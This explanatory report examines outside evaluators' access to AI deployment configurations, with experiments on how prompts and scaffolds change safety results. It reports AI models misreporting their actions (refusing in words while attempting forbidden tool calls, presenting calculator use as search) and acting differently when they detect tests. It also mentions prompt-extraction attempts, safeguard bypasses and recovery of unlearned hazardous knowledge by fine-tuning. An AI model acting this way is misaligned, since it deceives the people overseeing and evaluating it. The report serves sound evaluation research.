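# Giving outside evaluators access to confidential deployment configurations

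## What a deployment configuration is and why companies keep it secret

A deployment configuration is everything a company adds to an AI model to make the product people use. The model on its own takes in text and produces more text. The configuration includes a system prompt, which is hidden text placed before the user's messages with instructions for how the model should behave, and tools, which are outside functions the model can call, such as a search or a payment. It also includes settings, filters, and a scaffold (or "harness"), which is the program around the model that builds its prompts and runs its tool calls. Companies often treat much of this as confidential.

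This makes work harder for evaluators, the people and organisations outside a company who test its system or check its claims. Evaluators who test the bare model, or the model inside a scaffold they built themselves, may be testing something very different from what the public uses. Those who test the public product are testing the right system but can't tell which part of it produced which behaviour. Companies have some good reasons, and some weaker ones, for not giving the configuration to everyone who asks.

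### One request from start to finish

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, is convenient to examine because OpenAI publishes its scaffold code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens when a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

Before the user's sentence reaches the model, the scaffold, which runs on the user's own computer, packs it into a much larger request. The request includes a block of instructions that ships with Codex and differs from model to model, and a list of tool definitions, each with a name, a description and the parameters that the model has to fill in. Codex provides some of these tools, such as a shell for running commands. OpenAI's servers provide web search, and the user can add other tools, such as a weather service. After these, the request contains a note on which files and networks the shell may access,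 any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder and, finally, the sentence that the user typed.

OpenAI's server turns this package into the actual prompt and adds its own system message at the top, before the tools and instructions. So even here, where the scaffold's code is public, part of the prompt comes from a server that the user doesn't control.

The model now produces either a final reply or a tool call. In Bolin's example, the tool call is a command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times for a single user request, and if the conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the scaffold replaces it with a condensed version. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool.

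Other products follow much the same pattern. The scaffolds described in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such systems, also cap the steps and resources a task may use. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, the scaffold assembles the system prompt from modules: a persona, memories of earlier sessions, advice on using each tool, facts about the computer, safety rules and specialist skills. A program generates this kind of system prompt, so two users can easily get different ones.

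The remaining parts are the settings and the filters. Settings include the sampling parameters, which govern how the model picks each next fragment of text. Filters are usually separate classifiers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe one that checks prompts before they reach the model and another that checks outputs before they reach the user. Someone who sees only the final reply can't study these filters separately from the model, which Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count among the main weaknesses of testing from outside. Safeguards can also cover less than they seem to. For example, the Codex sandbox restricts the shell but not tools the user has connected, which need their own safeguards.

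### Developers and deployers

A developer trains a model, and a deployer builds a product on it. OpenAI does both for Codex, but the two are often separate companies. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists Claude Code and Codex, which come from model developers, alongside Cursor's agent, which comes from a code-editor company. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which rely on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. An evaluator could test all three families thoroughly and still know little about the 30 products. Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, and 135 of the index's 240 safety-related fields had no public information.

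How much of a deployer's configuration the developer sees depends on how the deployer runs the model. If the deployer rents the model over the internet, the system prompt and tool definitions pass through the developer's servers with every request, but the scaffold's code and any filters on the deployer's own machines do not have to. The developer might not keep the data it receives. OpenAI, for example, offers customers an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, under which it does not store their data. A deployer who uses a model with openly available weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) can run the whole product without the developer seeing any of it. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Codex has a switch that sends requests to a model on the user's own computer.

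An evaluator who has a good relationship with the developer may still be unable to examine the product, because the deployer holds the configuration and only the deployer can grant access to it.

### The trade-secret test

Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and if it has economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) has a very similar test, under which information can be secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A deployer that combines well-known tools with fairly ordinary instructions could still claim the combination as a trade secret.

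A trade secret is protected only while it stays secret. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the U.S. Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no obligation of confidentiality loses the property right in it. A company that emails its scaffold to a friendly academic without an agreement therefore risks losing its claim against everyone, not only the academic. If the academic has first accepted a duty of confidence, passing the material on without consent counts as misappropriation, and so does acquiring it from the academic while knowing of the breach. A company's lawyers will therefore want a signature before access, even when nobody doubts the evaluator's good faith.

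System prompts don't fit the test neatly, because users can sometimes get a product to reveal its own. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical question-answering system, sued a rival, Pathway Medical, accusing it of doing this. The complaint quotes inputs such as a question about an antibiotic followed by a request for "your pr0mpt". According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway replied that typing into a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. That defence has some legal support. American law expressly excludes reverse engineering from "improper means", though the term includes misrepresentation, and the EU directive permits people to test a product on public sale unless a valid contract forbids it.

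The court never decided the point. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that another defendant, Doximity, bought Pathway, and that OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025, planning to press the same allegations against Doximity. The scaffold's code probably has stronger legal protection than the system prompt, because the code is not in the text the model reads, so the model cannot simply repeat it.

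### Why companies want secrecy, and when an audit can override it

The first worry is copying. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code's scaffold, around 500,000 lines. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of the product's abilities come from the scaffold rather than the model, and that a competitor could use the code to improve its own products. Within hours, copies had spread across the code-sharing site GitHub, according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked*, and no lawsuit could make the code secret again. Evaluators can also spread know-how unintentionally, because the same few organisations test several competing companies. Charnock and colleagues list this among the risks of wider access.

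Still, companies don't keep every part of a configuration secret. OpenAI gives away the Codex scaffold. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts but leaves out the tool descriptions, which the programmer Simon Willison got by asking Claude.

The second worry is that disclosure would help attackers. A security researcher told Nolan that the leaked code could inform attempts to get around Claude Code's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large AI developers, similarly argues that a document detailed enough for someone to review a safeguard may be detailed enough for someone to defeat it. This argument seems right for some parts of a configuration, especially filter thresholds, but much weaker for a persona or a list of tools.

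Companies also keep configurations secret to avoid embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues mention the reputational damage that could follow if worrying behaviour became public. A system prompt can also embarrass a company if it contains an instruction that customers would dislike.

The case for an audit differs for each of these reasons. The fear of copying is a reason to bind the evaluator to silence, but a poor reason to refuse access, because an evaluator under a duty of confidence is not a rival. The EU directive already treats acquiring a trade secret in an audit required by statute as lawful, while leaving in force any duty of confidence that the law puts on the auditor. In the Monsanto case the Supreme Court, quoting a 1919 decision, held a manufacturer's secrecy to be "subject to the right of the State" to require disclosure. But the government had explicitly promised confidentiality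 for some of the data, and the Court held that breaking the promise could oblige the government to pay compensation. A legislature that wants auditors to see configurations would do well to state the terms before anyone submits anything.

The fear of attackers deserves more weight, but it mostly justifies limits on how evaluators store material and what they publish. It gives little reason to stop a vetted evaluator from reading a configuration on a monitored machine.

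Embarrassment is a very weak reason for secrecy, since an audit that can't report bad news is of little use. Under the EU directive, courts must dismiss a trade-secret claim against a person who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the public interest. But many embarrassing facts involve nothing illegal, and the contract will usually determine whether an evaluator may publish them, as well as what access the evaluator gets. Exceptions like the directive's help when some law requires or allows the disclosure, but in a purely voluntary evaluation the company can refuse to show anything.

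### The evaluator's secrets and the users' data

Evaluators also have reason to keep their unpublished test questions secret. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can change the system's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Production scaffolds log every model call, tool call and memory access, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes, so a secret test run on the live product may well end up in the company's records.

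Those same logs hold the users' data. A Codex request includes the user's folder names and the contents of any files the model has read, and requests in a product with memory include details from earlier conversations. Some audits need this kind of data. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, gives the example of testing a system for discriminatory loan recommendations, which might require personal data about the applicants. A company can decide to share its own secrets with an evaluator, but it isn't as free to share its users' data, even if the evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement. The configuration is sometimes easy to separate from user data, though. Anthropic said that the large Claude Code leak exposed no sensitive customer data.

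### Four kinds of access

Evaluators and companies describe access with a set of terms that Casper and colleagues adapted from software testing and extended.

**Black-box access** means that the evaluator can only send inputs and see outputs, like an ordinary chatbot user. Charnock and colleagues extend the term to special versions of a system, such as one with its filters switched off, as long as the evaluator still sees only inputs and outputs.

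**Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the internals. The evaluator might see the probability the model gives each possible next fragment of text, or the filters' decisions. Because the term covers many levels of access, readers learn little from it unless the evaluator also states which internals were visible.

**White-box access** lets an evaluator see all of a model's internals, including its weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients, which show how a small change in each number would change the result. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, or train it further. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto" version in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights.

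**Outside-the-box access** covers information about the system, including documents, source code, deployment details and the results of internal tests. Most of the deployment configuration falls here. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, white-box access does not by itself include this information, so an evaluator could have all of a model's weights without learning the public product's system prompt.

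Charnock and colleagues grade access to information separately from access to the model. Even their lowest grade for deployment configurations includes the system prompt and the model's tools and permissions. The middle grade adds non-public tool configurations and sampling settings, and only the highest includes the scaffold's architecture. OpenEvidence, by contrast, called its system prompt the "crown jewels" of its model in a complaint quoted by Troutman (2025).

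## How system prompts, tools and scaffolds change test results

Evaluators need access to a deployment configuration only if it substantially affects how a product behaves. Otherwise, they could test the bare model. Researchers can measure this effect by holding the model fixed and changing one part of the configuration. In experiments from 2026, changing the scaffold often made little difference to task scores but sometimes made a large one. Changing the system prompt or adding tools clearly changed safety results.

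### Task scores

GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on 139 of its questions, up to three times each, in three scaffolds. One was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts, looks at the result and repeats. Another had the model write a full plan before acting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5.

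The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault spoiled; if those count as failures, the gap is 14 points. ReAct, which did worst, also had a web browser instead of the search tool that the other scaffolds used, so the loop itself probably accounts for less than 28 points. Still, real products differ in their tools as well as their loops, so an evaluator who builds a substitute scaffold could easily make this kind of error.

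METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found no statistically significant difference between its own scaffolds and two commercial ones. It ran Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions and takes the best-rated one. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR ran the agents without a human user, though people who use these products often check in on the work.

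Other studies of coding agents also found small differences in scores. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but the number of tokens (fragments of text) used per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier and Li (2026) ran one model through 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code and found no significant improvement on 50 bug-fixing tasks. However, 50 tasks are too few to detect a small change.

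A competent general-purpose scaffold seems to bring out most of a model's ability on coding tasks. A scaffold is more likely to fall far short when it lacks something the task needs. For example, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes long hacking exercises on which GPT-5.5 did better when the scaffold condensed earlier context as the session grew. An evaluator whose scaffold lacked this feature would have underestimated the model.

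### Refusals and forbidden actions

A few sentences in a system prompt can change safety results more than any of these scaffolds changed task scores. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models mock tools for work in fields such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law, then asked them to do things they should not do, such as pull confidential patient records. Any attempt at a forbidden tool call counted as a failure. The researchers changed only the end of the system prompt between conditions. A cautious ending told the model to check that each action was authorised, an eager one told it to call tools proactively, and a neutral version added nothing.

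GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs when the prompt had the cautious ending, 31% with the neutral version and 16% with the eager ending. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied least, at 95%, 80% and 74%, partly because it often used no tools at all. Testing GPT-5.2 with only the neutral prompt would have given a poor idea of how it behaves in a product that uses either of the other two.

The models also sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden call. In 266 runs with the eager prompt, GPT-5.2 gave a refusal that contained no private data, but in 211 of those runs it had attempted a forbidden call. A black-box evaluator who sees only the final reply would score all 266 as safe.

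Even harmless tools can weaken refusals. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, sent 11 models harmful requests that combined text and images, such as a picture of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. Each model answered with no tools and then with four ordinary ones, including a zoom and a text reader. Every model refused less often when it had tools. The average drop was 5.7 percentage points, ranging from 2.3 for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

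The researchers then replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, and the failure rate stayed at about 34%. This suggests that calling tools matters more than what the tools return. This may be because the tool outputs bury the original request. When the researchers repeated the request just before the final answer, models refused more often. A deployer could build this fix into its scaffold, and an evaluator who used a different scaffold would miss its effect.

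*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports smaller average effects from scaffolds on their own, based on 60,112 scored answers from six models. The benchmarks tested for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether models refuse the right requests. ReAct and a scaffold that added a second agent as a critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points compared with the plain model. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately and then merges the answers, lowered the share by 7.3 points.

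Much of that last loss occurred because most of the questions were multiple-choice and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options. In a smaller test, Gringras restored the options, and four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. People seldom ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so the 7.3-point loss is probably a poor guide to products that use this scaffold.

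The same scaffold can also move different models' scores in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An evaluator therefore can't measure a scaffold's effect on one model and use it to correct another model's score.

### Hidden abilities and added dangers

An evaluator who tests only the released product can miss some of what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues warn that a product's guardrails can obscure the limits of the model's abilities. A model that refuses a test task gets a low score even if it could have done the task. The hidden ability still matters because a company can remove a filter, an attacker can bypass it, and another deployer can build on the same model without it. OpenAI reports that, in a test of GPT-5.5, the UK government's AI Security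 Institute found a way to bypass the safeguards, then used Codex to build a custom scaffold that applied the bypass repeatedly across a long session.

Someone who tests only the model can miss a danger that the configuration adds. For example, a model can describe how to export patient records, but it can't export any until a deployer connects it to a database.

A test of the bare model can also make a product look more dangerous than it is. In some of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, a separate program blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. With the neutral prompt, this cut the rate of private data leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, although the models attempted forbidden calls about as often. An evaluator with only the model would have seen the attempts but not the protection. To learn about both the model and the product,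 an evaluator has to test with the safeguards on and off.

### Grok and Claude Code

Configuration changes have caused serious failures in public products. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI traced the posts to an update made late on 7 July to code upstream of the bot. The update was active for 16 hours. In a statement quoted by Wccftech, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". After experimenting with the instructions, the company blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. They described Grok as "not afraid to offend people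 who are politically correct" and instructed it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human".

The lines about tone and human-like replies would look harmless to most readers. An instruction to match a post's tone causes harm when the post is hateful, so an evaluator would probably have had to run the whole product on real posts to notice the problem.

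xAI's explanation may also be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That line is not among the three that xAI blamed. Czopek thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too. An outsider could test this by running the same configuration around a different model, but would need the upstream code as well as the published prompt.

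Claude Code had a milder problem in April 2026. Anthropic added a line to the tool's system prompt to make it less wordy, found that the line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, and removed it four days later. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's test suite was too narrow to detect the 3% drop in quality, and its staff were using different builds from the public. Anthropic's full access to the model and configuration didn't help much when its staff were checking a slightly different product.

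### Shared and tailored harnesses

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, advises evaluators on which harness to use. The right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

An evaluator testing whether a model can do something should use the strongest credible setup, tailored to that model, with the tools and budget a capable user would have. The result may still be only a lower bound. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

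Comparing two models requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, and either one shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. METR's regular measurements work this way. This makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models, but it can understate what each could do with its own harness.

OpenAI recommends testing claims about safeguards with the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could mount, including any harness the attacker might build. A test that uses only simple prompts shows only how well the safeguards resist simple prompts.

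OpenAI asks those who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, which makes sense because many users of those models rely on it. OpenAI also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents. Codex is a less neutral choice for that purpose because, as METR points out, OpenAI has optimised it for its own models.

None of these setups is designed to show how a particular product treats its ordinary users. An evaluator needs the product's own configuration to test that, even if a better one is easy to build. OpenAI's guidance also leaves open how to choose a harness for tests of misalignment, where the concern is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI wants reports to describe the tools, harness and safeguards in the tested system, but makes this "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". A company could therefore follow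 the guidance without readers knowing exactly what the evaluator had tested.

### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI has also developed a way to predict a model's ordinary behaviour before releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using tools. After the release, OpenAI counts the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations to see how accurate its predictions were.

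Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They compared simulated deployment with OpenAI's usual test set of difficult prompts in cases where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. The simulation's typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no more accurate on average across all 20 categories than assuming nothing would change.

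The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of this error came from differences between the test environment and the live product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's. OpenAI made this error even though it had the model, the configuration and the conversations, so an outsider with a reconstructed scaffold could easily do worse.

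Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of examples from conventional evaluations.

Agents are harder to simulate, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, OpenAI had another model make up the tools' responses. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair initially chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, the matching code, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. Outside evaluators would rarely have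 any of these without the company's help.

For ordinary chat, public data can partly replace private conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own researchers, who caution that public data would need separate validation for agents.

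### Products built by deployers

Very little of this evidence comes from products that a deployer built on another company's model. Williams and colleagues left business customers' traffic out of their main study, including all traffic from the API that deployers use to access OpenAI's models. Gringras's main experiment used simple scaffolds rather than production frameworks, and Cartagena and Teixeira's tools were mock-ups. METR tested two real products, but both come from model developers.

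Takehi and colleagues also tested a commercial agent, a version of Google's Gemini with built-in image tools, and found that its refusals weakened too. They left it out of their main comparison because they could not control its tools. Evaluators of a deployer's product often face the same problem. A medical assistant might combine a rented model with a long specialist prompt, private documents and dozens of tools, any of which could change the model's behaviour. The deployer can measure their effects by switching them on and off one at a time, but an outside evaluator can do this only if the deployer provides the controls.

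## How much access an audit needs

Auditors disagree about how much access they need, partly because they audit different things. An auditor checking whether a lender treats black and white applicants equally needs records of the lender's decisions, while one checking whether a model is hiding an ability probably needs access to the model's internals, such as its weights.

### The dispute over black-box audits

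Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because evaluators can test only a tiny share of the possible inputs. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Black-box evaluators have to guess which inputs matter, and they are likely to miss a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger. Although one bad answer proves that a failure exists, evaluators can't rule out failures however many good answers they get.

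Access to the model's internals can provide a different kind of evidence. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the evaluator can only collect examples of the model's answers and look for pandering. With access to the activations, the evaluator could also train a small classifier to predict from them whether the user is liberal or conservative. If no classifier succeeds, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't adjust its answers to them.

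Casper and colleagues also object that a system can pass statistical tests for discrimination even if its underlying reasoning is biased, and that a black-box evaluator who finds a fault learns little about how to fix it. They conclude that evaluators should state what access they had and that audits intended to be more thorough need more access, but they don't demand full access for every audit.

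Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, replied in *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog, mathbabe. She says she doesn't have to guess at inputs because she uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. If the data show that it treated black patients badly, she considers the audit successful. She thinks finding the faulty component is work for engineers, and that an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest. She doesn't mind how a system reasons, as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

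This seems right for the audits O'Neil does, but she has much more than the black-box access that Casper and colleagues criticise. She gets a full history of decisions, which is confidential company data, because a client provides it or a regulator requires it. Outside researchers more often have to rely on querying the public product, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Historical data also doesn't exist before a product launches, and after a change to the system prompt, the old records describe a different product. The records also can't show how a system would respond to an attack that nobody has tried.

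O'Neil's point about engineers is also weaker when one company trains the model and another builds the product. A regulator may then need to know which component failed in order to know which company is responsible.

Later experiments support both sides, on different questions. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could access.

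In a fairness task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger auditors, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it without seeing the internals. Most of O'Neil's audits are of this kind.

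Access mattered far more when the developer cheated. In another task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's output for a different input, chosen to make the swap hard to detect. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored 0.5, however many queries they had. Full access raised the average to about 0.7. Both tasks used tiny models with five inputs, so the exact numbers probably don't carry over to commercial systems.

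Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Auditors that saw none of the model's activations scored 0.90 on average after training on 3,000 transcripts. Those that also saw one layer of activations scored 0.92 after 100 transcripts and 0.98 after 3,000. Deeper layers added almost nothing on average. But on kinds of lies that the auditors hadn't trained on, the average fell to 0.67 even with full access, and some auditors did no better than guessing. Real evaluators rarely know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so activations may be less useful to them than they were to auditors tested on familiar kinds of lies.

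Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to reveal a model's internals could offer evaluators more data or computing power instead. That could work well for a fairness audit, but it would have been useless for catching the swapped answers, because no number of queries helped the auditors that saw only outputs.

### What deeper access reveals about models

The clearest evidence for deeper access comes from attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Che and colleagues used eight "unlearning" methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model made by Meta. This gave them 65 versions of the model at various stages of forgetting. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or activations.

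The original model answered 70% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. The most successful unlearning method cut this to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so a black-box evaluator would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

One unlearning method held the score to 36% under every attack, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently. Fine-tuning with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples defeated every method that left the model useful.

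On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a prompt attack that it kept secret from the other researchers, and fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 versions. Researchers haven't shown that the same holds for much larger models.

These results bear most directly on models that users can fine-tune themselves. For a closed product they give a cautious estimate, since customers can't retrain the model but might one day find a better prompt. For this kind of test, the evaluator needs only an interface that accepts training examples, not a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues count such an interface as grey-box access.

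Deeper access can also help when a model detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it acts. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, the share of runs with covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such reasoning, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary black-box access doesn't let an evaluator edit a model's reasoning, so an outsider couldn't have run this experiment without OpenAI's help.

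Evaluators can't always tell from a model's written reasoning whether it is aware of being tested. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have access to the model's raw reasoning and activations, to fine-tuning, and to versions with fewer safeguards. If a company has a way to suppress a model's awareness of tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to use it too.

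Apollo Research tests models for deception, so it has an interest in getting this access, but its case is fairly strong. I think the case goes too far only if one takes literally Apollo's advice to assume that awareness always affects black-box results.

When OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.2 was no more likely to classify the replays as tests than the originals. For ordinary chat, realistic test material can partly substitute for access to a model's internals. Nobody has shown that this is also true for tests of dangerous abilities.

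### Running a configuration and reading it

These experiments all gave evaluators more access to a model, but none measured what an evaluator gains from access to a system prompt, a set of tools or a scaffold. An evaluator can ask to run a deployment configuration, read it, or both.

Running a configuration means sending inputs through the real product, or an exact copy, and observing the results. This shows how the parts behave together, which is hard to predict from reading the text. Few people reading Grok's instruction to match the tone of a post would have expected antisemitic replies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that safe components can combine into an unsafe system. If the company hosts the copy, an evaluator can run the configuration without reading any of it.

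Reading the configuration shows what the product is set up to do in situations the evaluator hasn't thought to test. For example, a scaffold might send some users' requests to a different model at busy times, and an evaluator who tested only at quiet times would miss this. Reading also helps explain results. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who has the system prompt can tell whether a model failed to answer a dangerous question because it lacked the ability or because it was instructed not to. But the text can't show whether the model follows its instructions.

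An evaluator who can read a system's records but can't run the system is also limited. After OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues. Without that access, investigators can work out what happened but can't check whether it would happen again.

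Giving an auditor extra material can also distort a test. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to test another and a panel of models scores the results from 1 to 10. The researchers gave the auditing model an unrelated open-source codebase to make its scenarios more realistic. In two of the four pairings of auditor and target, scores for cheating on impossible coding tasks fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. The other two pairings already scored close to the minimum.

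When the auditor instead got records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, the cheating scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of the benchmark, without any records, produced most of the same increase. Neither kind of material consistently changed the scores for sycophancy or for following harmful instructions. None of this material was a deployment configuration, and human auditors may react differently. Still, evaluators would do well to run some of their tests before they read a configuration and report what they had read.

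Charnock and colleagues describe three grades of disclosure. The lowest includes the system prompt and the list of tools and permissions, which show what the product is supposed to do and what it can act on. The middle grade adds the tool settings, which show which data and applications the tools connect to. Without those settings, an evaluator might know that an agent can search company files but not whether the files include the payroll. Only the highest grade includes the scaffold's architecture, which lets an evaluator see how the product filters outside documents and test whether someone could exploit those documents.

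The material shown at the highest grade of access is also the most useful to a competitor or an attacker. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies provide it on servers that cut off access after an agreed period.

### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by combining these grades with access to the model and time for testing. They match these levels to the EU Code of Practice's wording on "appropriate" access.

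| Level | Access to the model | Configuration disclosed | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs, outputs and written reasoning; versions without safety training; filters on or off | System prompt, tools and permissions | At least 20 |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control of sampling, token probabilities and the filters' decisions | Adds tool settings and sampling settings | At least 20 |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Adds the scaffold's architecture | More than 20 |

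AL1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and AL2 a model much more capable than the last. AL3 is for cases where the decision to release depends on the results, such as a large jump in ability. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today. In practice, evaluators often get much less time than even AL1 requires. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

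The levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities and fit product audits less well. Evaluators can see how the scaffold works only at AL3, where they also have access to the model's gradients. Someone auditing a shopping assistant may need the scaffold but not the gradients. Companies can mix levels by giving more access to the configuration than to the model, and they probably should for most product audits.

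Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, have similar names but instead describe how much confidence an audit provides, especially about a company as a whole.

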